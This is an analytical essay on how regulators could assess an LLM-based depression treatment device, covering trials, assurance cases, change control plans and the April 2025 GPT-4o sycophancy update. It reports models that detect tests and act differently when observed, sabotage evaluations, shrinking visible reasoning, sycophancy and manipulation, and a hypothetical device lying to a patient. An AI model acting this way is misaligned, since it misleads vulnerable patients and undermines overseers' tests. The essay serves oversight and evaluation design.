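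The easiest way to inspect a model has been to read the reasoning it writes before answering, but that reasoning is becoming less revealing. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers had expected. If a device file relied on reasoning text that showed no problems, that text would be weak evidence that the model had considered nothing else.

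No interpretability method can yet show that a device won't mislead a patient in the ninth week of use. For now, these methods are better at finding faults and giving reasons to doubt good test scores, and a manufacturer with access to them should use them for both.

### Tests that resemble real use

Testers can also try to make the test indistinguishable from real use. If a model can't tell the two apart, its behavior can't depend on the difference. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment settings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. The researchers also examined whether the models could distinguish testing from deployment. AISI has cautioned that its later tests of this kind covered a limited number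 of scenarios and that models may know they are being evaluated.

Some features of a medical device make realistic tests easier to build. The depression device runs in one app, with one system prompt, and does little except exchange messages, so a tester has fewer details to fake than in a simulated company full of files and tools. If patients in an earlier study have consented, testers can base simulated messages on real ones, including the typing errors and the gaps of several days between messages.

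To check whether the tests pass for real use, the manufacturer could show the underlying model a mixture of real and test conversations and ask which are which. If the model is right in 90% of cases, the tests are too easy to spot. A score near 50% is encouraging, though not conclusive, since a model might use a cue that it doesn't report when asked. The manufacturer can also run matched conversations with and without obvious signs of a test. If the device flatters 1% of patients when the signs are present and 3% when they are absent, the manufacturer has measured part of the effect that signs of testing have on the device's behavior, and should base its claim on a rate of at least 3%.

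### The assurance case

Test counts, judge errors, training records and internal readouts can't be combined into one number, so a manufacturer needs to show how they fit together. Engineers use an assurance case, a structured argument that starts with a claim about a product, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. In guidance completed in 2014, after a series of recalls, the FDA recommended that makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body at a set rate, organize their safety evidence this way.

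A pump maker might claim that its pump won't deliver an overdose. To support this, the maker would list the ways an overdose could happen, such as a sticking key, a software fault or free flow through the tube, and claim that the design controls each one. It would provide a test or an analysis as evidence for each control. A reviewer can then question the list, a test, or whether the test supports the claim.

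AI developers have begun to write something similar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes eight main claims about the danger from its models' behavior in high-stakes settings. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Four further claims support it, drawing on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and test results. One limitation the company lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

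METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. A device regulator would be in a stronger position because it can ask for the underlying data and refuse authorization if the company won't supply them.

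An assurance case can also make a weak argument look authoritative. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A company that writes an argument for its own chatbot is similarly tempted to assume the conclusion it wants to reach.

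### A case for "does not falsely reassure suicidal patients"

The claim first has to become specific. In the following sketch, the limits are invented:

> When a patient using the device under its labeled conditions shows signs of suicide risk that qualified clinicians would act on, the device plays down the danger or fails to direct the patient to human help in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations. This limit applies separately under each listed pressure.

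Five smaller claims would support it:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The definition captures dangerous reassurance | Independent clinicians grade the same transcripts and agree | They disagree about indirect signs, such as a patient giving away a pet |
| The scenarios cover how patients reveal risk | Real conversations, crisis-line experience, a search for missed cases | A search keeps finding new kinds of failure |
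| The rate is below the limit in tests | At least 3,000 independent conversations without a failure for each pressure | Most of the conversations are paraphrases |
| The graders miss few failures | Clinicians read flagged conversations and a sample of the rest | The judge misses more failures among the most distressed patients |
| Patients get the same behavior as testers | Disguised tests, matched tests with and without signs of testing, internal readouts | The device behaves worse when signs of a test are absent |

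All five have to be true. If a reviewer were 95% confident in each and they were independent, the reviewer could be only 77% confident that all five were true. The last row is currently the weakest, because no one has shown how to establish it for a leading model. A reviewer could accept some doubt there if the manufacturer added a separate safeguard, such as a simple program that displays a crisis line whenever a patient mentions suicide, whatever the model writes. The program wouldn't catch every indirect sign, but it would work the same way even if the model recognized that it was being tested.

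The third row is also demanding. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 94% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm with its ordinary claude.ai system prompt, and in 60% without a system prompt. That test covers much more than false reassurance, and Anthropic doesn't offer the model as a treatment. Even so, the model failed in some way in one conversation in 17, and much of its good behavior depended on a prompt that a device maker would replace with its own.

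The manufacturer shouldn't be the only one looking for defeaters. The FDA could have an independent team spend a fixed period trying to disprove the claim in each row, and require the manufacturer to include the team's findings in the case. If the team gets the device to tell a suicidal patient that the feeling will pass and there is no need to call anyone, the manufacturer has to repair the device or narrow the claim.

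## Whether clinical trials make claims about behavior unnecessary

A manufacturer could argue that a good clinical trial makes an assurance case unnecessary. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled explanation of how it works, because trials showed that patients did better on it. The manufacturer might say that a chatbot's character is likewise irrelevant if depressed patients recover with it and come to no harm. On this view, any harmful flattery would have shown up in the trial results, and the regulator has no reason to police flattery that does no harm.

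Much of this argument is right. The legal standard requires regulators to weigh benefits and risks to health, which a trial measures directly, and a trial can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. But the argument depends on four assumptions: that the trial tested the device patients will use, that it was large enough to detect serious harms, that those harms appeared before it ended, and that the only thing that matters about how a device treats patients is their health afterward.

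### What the trials have found

The first randomized trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth laboratory had been developing since 2019. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes the study and appeared in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The team recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, then gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

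Symptoms fell significantly more in the Therabot group at four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating concerns. These figures compare users with their own starting scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the app. Users spent an average of about six hours with the app and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a human therapist.

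However, Nicholas Jacobson, who led the trial, told the FDA's advisers that staff monitored every message in near real time. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

Later trials used other comparisons, with mixed results:

- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT, or assessments alone. Both chatbots reduced depression more than assessments alone, but Kuta and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.
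- Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, compared a conversational AI with group therapy and a waiting list among 977 university students. Over 12 weeks and a three-month follow-up, the AI reduced anxiety more than either alternative, and depression more than the waiting list.
- Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports a trial in which 400 people who were pregnant or had a young infant received either a maternal health chatbot or monthly children's books. After 12 months, the groups did not differ significantly in anxiety or depression.

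*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 20 trials. The average effect on depression was 0.21 standard deviations, or about one point on a 27-point questionnaire if scores have a standard deviation of five. A more cautious calculation gave a confidence interval that included zero. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk.

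### What the FDA's advisers and critics asked for

FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* for the November 2025 meeting notes that many people in behavioral health studies improve on a placebo. Researchers therefore usually include a sham or active control that matches the device in everything except the therapeutic element. A trial like Therabot's, which used a waiting list as its control, can't separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of attention, because people on the waiting list get neither.

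The committee agreed that waiting lists may not be ideal controls. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, suggested alternatives including medication, a walk, and talking to a chatbot about something unrelated to health. The choice affects what the manufacturer has proved. If the control group used ChatGPT, a good result would show that the device is better than something many patients already have.

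According to the FDA's minutes, the committee also wanted:

- few exclusions, so that participants resemble real patients
- measures of daily functioning and patients' own reports, in addition to the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire
- the rate at which the device misses safety events
- evaluation in steps, beginning with clinicians overseeing the device

For an over-the-counter version, the FDA's summary also lists high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period. Committee member Ray Dorsey asked for years of safety data on thousands of people.

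Abrams, speaking for the advocacy group Public Citizen, was stricter in *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*. He said the FDA should require large randomized studies with strong comparison groups and put such devices in class III by default. As a warning about weak evidence, he cited an authorized computer game for attention deficit disorder that had shown little, if any, effectiveness. But he also wanted standardized reviews of the software and data on how its responses change over time. The committee wanted to know how often a device misses danger, and neither it nor Abrams treated a trial as a substitute for evidence about behavior.

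### Whether the trial tested the same device

The Therabot results apply to a chatbot monitored by staff. At the rates in the trial, 10,000 unsupervised patients would raise about 1,400 safety concerns with nobody to respond, and receive about 1,200 inappropriate replies that nobody would correct. Some of those patients would probably get help elsewhere, but the trial can't show how many would come to harm. In Dartmouth's announcement, the researchers caution that such software can become dangerous in a crisis without clinician oversight. The depression device would run with nobody watching, so it would need more evidence than a supervised trial provides.

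The committee's stepwise approach could help. Staff would watch every conversation at first and record each time they had to step in. If that became rare enough, the manufacturer could test the device with less supervision. That decision would then depend on how often the device's behavior had required staff to step in.

The model may also change after the trial. The maternal chatbot study enrolled its first participants in October 2023 and finished follow-up in December 2025, and its results were reported in November 2026. A supplier can replace a foundation model several times in that period. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA's advisers that it is nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly.

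A manufacturer that wants to apply an old trial to a new version of a model has to argue that the new version treats patients the same way in the respects that matter. This is a claim about the model's dispositions, so a manufacturer that relies on a trial may need such claims more as the trial ages.

### Rare harms and late ones

Suppose a device seriously harms 1 in 1,000 patients, and 200 patients use it in a trial. The chance that none of them is harmed is

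(1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 0.82

The trial would therefore miss the harm completely 82% of the time, or 90% of the time if only half of the 200 used the device and the rest were controls. Yet if 100,000 patients later used it, about 100 would be harmed.

A case of self-harm during a trial wouldn't show that the device caused it, because some depressed patients harm themselves without any device. If 1% of the control group harmed themselves and the device raised the rate to 1.1%, researchers would need about 163,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

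Behavior is easier to count because it is usually more common than the harm it causes. In the earlier invented example, flattery in 1 of 200 conversations harmed 6 of 1,000 patients. If 200 patients in a trial had 36 conversations each, reviewers could expect about one harmed patient but 36 flattering conversations, so they could learn much more from the conversations. The model would also have less reason to suspect a test, because the patients would be real. Manufacturers should have independent clinicians grade trial transcripts, which are probably the most realistic behavioral evidence available before sale.

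Asking participants about harm is less informative. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, about 37% of app users and 38% of controls reported an adverse event, and none was serious. App users reported 190 events, and only one of those reports mentioned the app negatively. This is good evidence against common, obvious harms, but not against harms that patients don't notice, such as false reassurance.

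Dependence may take longer to appear than most trials last. Therabot's researchers measured symptoms for eight weeks. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* is a meta-analysis of ten trials, mostly of older, non-generative products. Only two of those trials followed participants for three months after treatment. A patient might recover by week eight and be unable to make a decision without the device by month ten. The PHQ-9 might not detect this, because its questions cover symptoms of depression, not reliance on software.

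Testers can check in the first week whether the device encourages patients to see friends and to finish treatment on time. A bad result would be an early warning of dependence, though only long follow-up can show how many patients develop it. The military psychiatrist Anthony Becker told the FDA's advisers about patients whose attachment to AI tools had undermined their plans to see more people. His account shows that the risk is real, but it doesn't show how many patients are affected.

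### Deceiving a patient who gets better

Suppose a patient wants to stop treatment in week three. The device tells him that nine in ten people with his symptoms recover if they finish the program, a figure it has made up. He stays, his PHQ-9 score falls from 16 to 6, and the trial records a success.

One objection to the lie is that he made a medical decision on false information and might have chosen medication if he had known the truth. A defender of the outcomes-only view could reply that the lie may have helped him, but medicine doesn't generally accept that as a reason for doctors to deceive patients. Under the AMA's ethics code, for example, doctors should obtain a patient's general consent before using a placebo.

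The FDA has a weaker basis for objecting, because reasonable assurance concerns health benefits and the risk of illness or injury, and this patient is healthier. But according to the FDA's briefing, the agency considers patients' preferences as part of the evidence if researchers collect them in a structured, scientific way. A manufacturer could ask patients whether they would accept a device that sometimes lies to keep them in treatment. If most refused, the FDA could count that against the device despite a successful trial. No trial can determine whether such lies are unethical even when patients would accept them.

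### Sycophancy as a surrogate endpoint

If waiting for patient outcomes takes too long, a regulator could try to use a sycophancy score as a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for a clinical outcome. The FDA approves drugs for lowering blood pressure, without waiting to count strokes, because many trials have linked lower blood pressure to fewer strokes.

A plausible surrogate can still mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

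To validate a sycophancy score, researchers would need to establish several things:

1. There is a believable way for flattery to make depression worse.
2. Patients who receive more flattery do worse.
3. Reducing flattery improves outcomes in a randomized comparison.
4. The relationship holds across different devices, so that a change in the score predicts how much patients will benefit.

The invented conversation about quitting work makes the first plausible. The second is weak evidence by itself. In the maternal chatbot study, participants who used the chatbot more were more anxious, but Yesil notes that anxious people may have used it more. Similarly, a device might flatter the most distressed patients because they ask for approval more often.

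The third requires a trial of two versions of one device that differ only in how much they flatter. The effect would probably be smaller than the 0.21 standard deviations that the meta-analysis found for chatbots as a whole. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 patients in each group. Researchers would also have to track how many patients quit, because a device trained never to flatter might seem cold. If patients quit before it could help them, their health would get worse even though the device's sycophancy score had improved.

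The evidence so far is far from validating such a score. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, which concluded that it remains unclear how often chatbots are sycophantic and how this affects users. A manufacturer therefore can't treat a lower score as proof that its patients will recover faster.

Not every behavioral limit has to pass this test. Nobody asks the maker of an infusion pump to run a trial showing that overdoses are dangerous before testing whether the pump prevents them. Telling a suicidal patient there is no need to call anyone is just as obviously dangerous. Validation matters most when a behavior's effect on health is uncertain, as with mild flattery, or when a manufacturer wants to claim that good behavior improves health.

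### Which questions need which evidence

| Question | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| Does the device relieve depression better than an active control? | Trial |
| Does it miss signs of suicide risk? | Behavioral tests and graded trial transcripts |
| Does it deceive patients who improve? | Behavioral tests and graded trial transcripts |
| Is it safe without staff watching? | Both, with supervision reduced in steps |
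| Do patients become dependent on it? | Both, with long follow-up |
| Does less flattery lead to better health? | Both, in a trial of two versions |
| Does an old trial apply to a new version? | Both, with a behavioral comparison of the versions |

The two kinds of evidence can conflict. Suppose the depression device clearly beats an active control, but graders find that it discourages patients from contacting their doctor in 1 of 300 conversations. The FDA could decide that the recoveries outweigh the risk. But nothing suggests that the benefit depends on the bad advice, so it would be better to require a repair first, unless the delay would harm patients more than the fault would. The repaired device would differ from the one in the trial, so the manufacturer would have to show that it still helps patients.

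## Predetermined change control plans and behavior that must stay the same

A manufacturer that repaired the depression device after its trial would normally need a new FDA submission if the repair could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The same is true of most improvements to the model. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA authorize such changes in advance. A disposition claim makes the plan harder to write, because the claim applies to one version of the device and every update creates a new version.

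### What a plan contains

Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Act. Under that section, a manufacturer doesn't need a new 510(k), or a supplement to a premarket approval, for a change that is consistent with an authorized plan. The device must already be safe and effective without the change, so a company can't sell a faulty product on the promise of fixing it later. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

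Section 515C covers only those two routes, but the FDA also accepts plans in De Novo requests, the likely route for the depression device. The agency explains its approach in nonbinding guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it, how often updates will come, and whether every copy of the device will get them.
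- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, adopted the same structure in August 2026. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) calls for acceptance criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful".

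The FDA wants a plan to cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It gives three examples: retraining a model to improve its measured performance, accepting input from new equipment, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device must keep its intended use. In one of the agency's hypothetical cases, a company that makes skin-lesion software for doctors wants to offer a version to patients. The company would need a new submission because the patient version brings risks that the plan didn't consider.

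If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded. The one exception is that the manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This exception could be easy to abuse in tests of behavior, because a manufacturer can blame almost any failed conversation on the grader.

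### New thermometers for a contraceptive app

Natural Cycles is an app that uses a woman's temperature to estimate when she is fertile. It marks days as green (not fertile) or red. In 2024 the company filed a 510(k) that left the software unchanged and asked only for a plan to add more wearable thermometers. Innolitics' *PCCPs* (2026) lists the criteria a new thermometer has to meet:

| Measure | Criterion |
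| --- | --- |
| Day-to-day variation in temperature | Upper confidence limit no higher than 0.234 |
| Temperature change at ovulation, divided by that variation | Lower confidence limit at least 2.04 |
| Cycles in which the app detects ovulation | Lower confidence limit at least 85.5% |
| Detections within two days of the date from a hormone test | Lower confidence limit at least 76.1% |
| Positive percent agreement, which falls when the app wrongly marks fertile days green | Lower confidence limit at least 96.5% |
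| Green days | At most two more red days per cycle than with an oral thermometer |

All six are performance metrics. The last is there because an app that marked every day red would never expose anyone to an unplanned pregnancy, but would be useless. None measures how the app treats its user, which is reasonable for a product that doesn't hold conversations.

The plan the FDA authorized for UpDoc, the insulin-dosing software, comes closer to holding a behavior constant, since it allows changes only if the dosing logic stays deterministic. An engineer can confirm that by reading the code, whereas the manufacturer of the depression device would have to measure flattery again after every update.

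### What a plan would need to hold a behavior constant

Under the FDA's existing guidance, the manufacturer should test both the specifications that a change is meant to improve and those it might disturb. If a limit on flattery is one of the device's specifications, the manufacturer has to check it after each update that could affect it. If the specifications include no such limit, the manufacturer can follow the plan perfectly while the device becomes more flattering.

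A clause for the depression device might read as follows (an invented draft):

After any change to the model, its settings, the system prompt or the filters, the manufacturer gives the same test conversations to the new version, the version in use and the version first authorized. Some conversations come from a fixed set, and independent clinicians write the rest for each update. Under each listed pressure, the rate at which the new version praises a plan to withdraw without asking why must not exceed either earlier version's rate by more than the stated margin, and must stay within the limit in the original claim. The manufacturer keeps the replaced version ready to run and restores it within 24 hours if the new version breaches that limit in patients' conversations.

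The fixed set makes results comparable from year to year. But developers get to know it, and its examples may end up in a supplier's training data. If a new version does much better on the fixed set than on the fresh cases, the manufacturer has probably fitted the device to the test. Fresh cases vary in difficulty, so all three versions have to answer the same ones.

Comparing each update only with the version before it would let the behavior drift. If every version could be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could raise the rate of flattery from 4% to 9% without failing a test. The FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original and the most recent version. Congress similarly barred competitors from using a version changed under a plan as their predicate.

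The rollback rule would go further than the guidance. FDA staff only list, among many questions for manufacturers to consider, whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version. A company that hasn't settled this in advance will have to decide whether and how to roll back while patients are using the faulty version.

The plan should also let the manufacturer add behaviors to the list. Changing an authorized plan generally requires a new submission, so without this provision, a manufacturer that discovers a new kind of flattery might have a reason not to add a test for it to the plan.

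### How large the test has to be

The FDA gives the hypothetical example of a hospital monitor whose manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms. The update must do this without lowering sensitivity by more than a "non-inferiority margin", the largest loss that the plan accepts. A plan can treat sycophancy in the same way, allowing an update that improves something else only if sycophancy rises by no more than the margin.

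Take a device that gives a sycophantic reply to 4% of test prompts, and a margin of one percentage point. The manufacturer wants a version that is no worse to pass 90% of the time, and a version that is a full point worse to pass only 2.5% of the time. These choices correspond to the values 1.28 and 1.96 in the standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01² ≈ 8,100

Each version therefore has to answer about 8,100 independent prompts. If the old version gives 324 sycophantic replies and the new one gives 348, the increase is 0.3 percentage points and its upper confidence limit is 0.9, so the update passes. If the new version gives 365, the increase is 0.5 points and the upper limit is 1.1, so the update fails.

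Testing four pressures separately would take about 32,000 prompts per version. A paraphrase of an existing prompt would count as less than a full additional prompt. An LLM judge that missed some failures would make the difference between versions look smaller than it is. Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number needed. If half of each version's failures occur on prompts where the other also fails, about 4,200 prompts are enough.

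A margin of one percentage point may also be too large. The earlier invented example had 36,000 conversations among 1,000 patients, and one flattering conversation in 30 caused harm. If the test prompts reflected real use, one extra point would mean 360 more flattering conversations and 12 more patients harmed. A margin of 0.1 points would reduce that to about one patient, but the test would need 100 times as many prompts, more than 800,000 per version, and no panel of clinicians could write that many independent cases.

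Manufacturers will therefore be tempted to choose a margin that is practical to test, then justify it. A device that behaves well from the start needs fewer test prompts. With a starting rate of 0.4% instead of 4%, the same 0.1-point margin takes about 84,000 prompts. That is still a lot, so a reviewer may have to accept a wider margin at first and ask the manufacturer to show what that margin would mean for patients.

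### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic, although most of its tests looked good. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI published its first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, 2025, according to VentureBeat (2025), and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

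In the first account, OpenAI said it had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, and had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second account describes several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The manipulative model that Williams and colleagues described the year before had learned from the same kind of rating.

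OpenAI checked the combined model before release:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Prepared tests, including tests of behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some thought the behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these focused mainly on malicious users. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI chose to rely on good metrics despite the unease of a few testers, and later called this "the wrong call".

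The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that the new version wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

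The behavior also contradicted OpenAI's published rules for its models, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals were so clearly different from the ones the company wanted.

### Whether a performance-only plan would have stopped it

GPT-4o wasn't a medical device, but the depression device could receive a similar update. If the device's change control plan had only performance criteria, such as accuracy on clinical questions and patients' ratings, the update would probably pass. OpenAI's results on the nearest equivalents of these criteria looked good, and users' ratings contributed to the problem.

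Other parts of the plan might have helped. The FDA asks manufacturers which parts of the training process they intend to alter, so a new reward based on patients' ratings should appear in the description of modifications. A reviewer who knew about the earlier experiments could have objected to it. If the company added the reward without listing it, the update would fall outside the plan and probably need a new submission. The FDA also asks manufacturers to assess the combined effect of their changes, but this would have added little because OpenAI did test the changes in combination and had no test for what went wrong.

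A plan with a criterion for sycophancy would have had a much better chance of catching the change. Users noticed it within days, so the increase was probably well over one percentage point, and a test with 8,100 prompts should detect an increase of that size. But the prompts would have to resemble what people actually say. OpenAI also found that a user's stored memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, which a test would miss if every conversation started with no stored memory.

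The testers' unease is harder to build into a plan because regulators want quantitative criteria, but a manufacturer can define in advance how it will respond. For example, if two clinicians on the test panel independently report that the device's manner has changed, the company could hold the update until it has designed and run a test for the change they describe. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such qualitative signals, even when its metrics look good.

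### When the supplier changes the model

OpenAI was changing its own product, but a device built on a rented foundation model could start behaving differently even though its manufacturer changed nothing. Patients would then be using a version that the FDA never authorized and that no plan covers.

The usual precaution is version pinning, in which the device always requests one particular dated version of the model instead of the newest. This keeps the model itself the same, but the supplier may still change the filters or hidden instructions around it. OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o shows how quickly a new system prompt can alter behavior. Suppliers also retire old versions. Once the originally authorized version is gone, the manufacturer can't run new cases on it, and so can't make the comparison that prevents drift. The manufacturer should at least save that version's replies to the fixed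 test set before it is retired.

A contract can require a supplier to give notice of changes. Since February 2026 the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device manufacturers. Where applicable, the standard calls for a written agreement that a supplier will give notice before making changes that affect whether its product meets the buyer's requirements. But the supplier may not know which changes matter. OpenAI, for example, didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. The contract for a device should therefore require notice of every change to the model and to anything the supplier puts around it.

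The notice period has to be long enough for the manufacturer to test the successor and, if it fails, arrange an alternative. According to Innolitics, the FDA often takes 60 to 120 days to review a 510(k), and the manufacturer also needs time to prepare the submission. If the old version is retired before then, patients could lose their treatment in the middle of a 12-week program. A manufacturer could avoid this risk by running an openly available model on its own servers, where nobody else can change or retire it, but it would then have to find and fix the model's faults itself.

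A plan could also authorize replacing the model. Natural Cycles is a partial precedent, because its plan lets the company add other firms' thermometers if they pass the tests. But a thermometer supplies one number, and six criteria cover most of what could go wrong with it, whereas a foundation model supplies all of the depression device's output. A plan that allowed any future model would amount to authorizing a device that doesn't exist yet, and the FDA would be right to refuse it. A minor update from the same supplier is a more plausible candidate, if the supplier discloses what it changed.

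Whether suppliers have duties of their own is unsettled. The FDA Group, a consultancy, describes a petition about models that handle both images and text and that hospitals may later adapt with their own data. The petition asks the FDA whether such a model is a finished device that needs authorization or only a component. If the FDA treats foundation models as components, responsibility will stay mostly with the device manufacturer.

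### Side effects of small changes

A critic could argue that no plan can work for a language model, because one small change may shift many behaviors at once. There is considerable evidence that changes meant to improve a model can have such side effects. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. When Chen and colleagues retrained a model to refuse illogical requests, it also refused some reasonable ones. In Williams and colleagues' travel-booking task, filtering the training data replaced one fault with another.

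One response is to test many behaviors after every change, but each added test gives a harmless update another chance to fail. If the plan lists 20 behaviors and a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all 20 is only about 12%, assuming the results are independent. To raise that to 90%, the manufacturer would need about 15,700 prompts per behavior for each version instead of 8,100, or more than 300,000 per version across all 20 behaviors. A company with a good automated grader could handle that many.

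But the list can contain only behaviors that somebody has thought of. To look for others, clinicians could read pairs of conversations from the old and new versions, without knowing which is which, and describe any differences. The manufacturer would have to explain any unintended differences before releasing the update. This is a more disciplined form of the hands-on testing that came closest to catching the GPT-4o problem. However, a few hundred pairs won't reveal a behavior that affects one patient in 10,000.

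A plan can therefore limit how much the behaviors it names can change, but it can't show that nothing else has changed. This matters more for some updates than for others. Correcting an outdated crisis-line number is unlikely to make the device more flattering, but retraining it on patients' ratings or switching to another foundation model might. For the first conversational devices, the FDA could authorize plans for updates like the first and require a new submission for updates like the other two. This would delay some useful repairs, so a manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault should be able to return to an earlier authorized version while it waits for the FDA's decision.

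## Monitoring and reporting behavior after a device is on sale

A manufacturer can return to an earlier version only if it knows that the current one is misbehaving. US law requires device makers to investigate complaints and to report certain harms and faults. This works well when a pump stops, but less well for flattery, because a patient who enjoys the depression device's praise has no reason to complain.

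### Duties after sale

Four sets of rules apply:

- Under the FDA's quality rules, the manufacturer has to record and evaluate complaints. The main requirements are in clause 8.2.2 of ISO 13485.
- Under 21 CFR Part 803, the manufacturer has to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions.
- Under 21 CFR Part 806, it has to report certain corrections and removals promptly and, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, keep records of all of them.
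- Under section 522 of the Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to carry out surveillance of a device.

A correction can be a change to software that patients already use. If GPT-4o had been a medical device, both of OpenAI's repairs in April 2025 (the new system prompt and the return to the earlier version) would have been corrections. The FDA also counts a correction as a recall if the product violated the law, even though patients don't send anything back.

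Section 522 is the only one of the four that can make a company look for a problem nobody has raised. The eCFR limits it to class II and III devices that meet at least one of three criteria. The first is that the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, and the depression device could meet it. The others cover long-term implants and life support outside a hospital or similar facility. The FDA could, for example, order the manufacturer to find out how many patients can't manage without the device after a year. But the duty starts only when the FDA issues an order, so someone at the agency must already suspect a problem.

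### When a flattering reply is a malfunction

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". Performance specifications include every claim in the labeling. If a manufacturer includes a limit on flattery in its specifications or labeling, a breach of that limit is therefore a malfunction.

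Without such a limit, the FDA would have to rely on the second half of the definition. It could argue that a treatment for depression isn't performing as intended when it encourages a patient to cut off his sister. The manufacturer could reply that the device delivered its exercises and the patient's symptoms improved. A written limit would settle the argument, so companies have another reason not to write one unless the FDA requires it.

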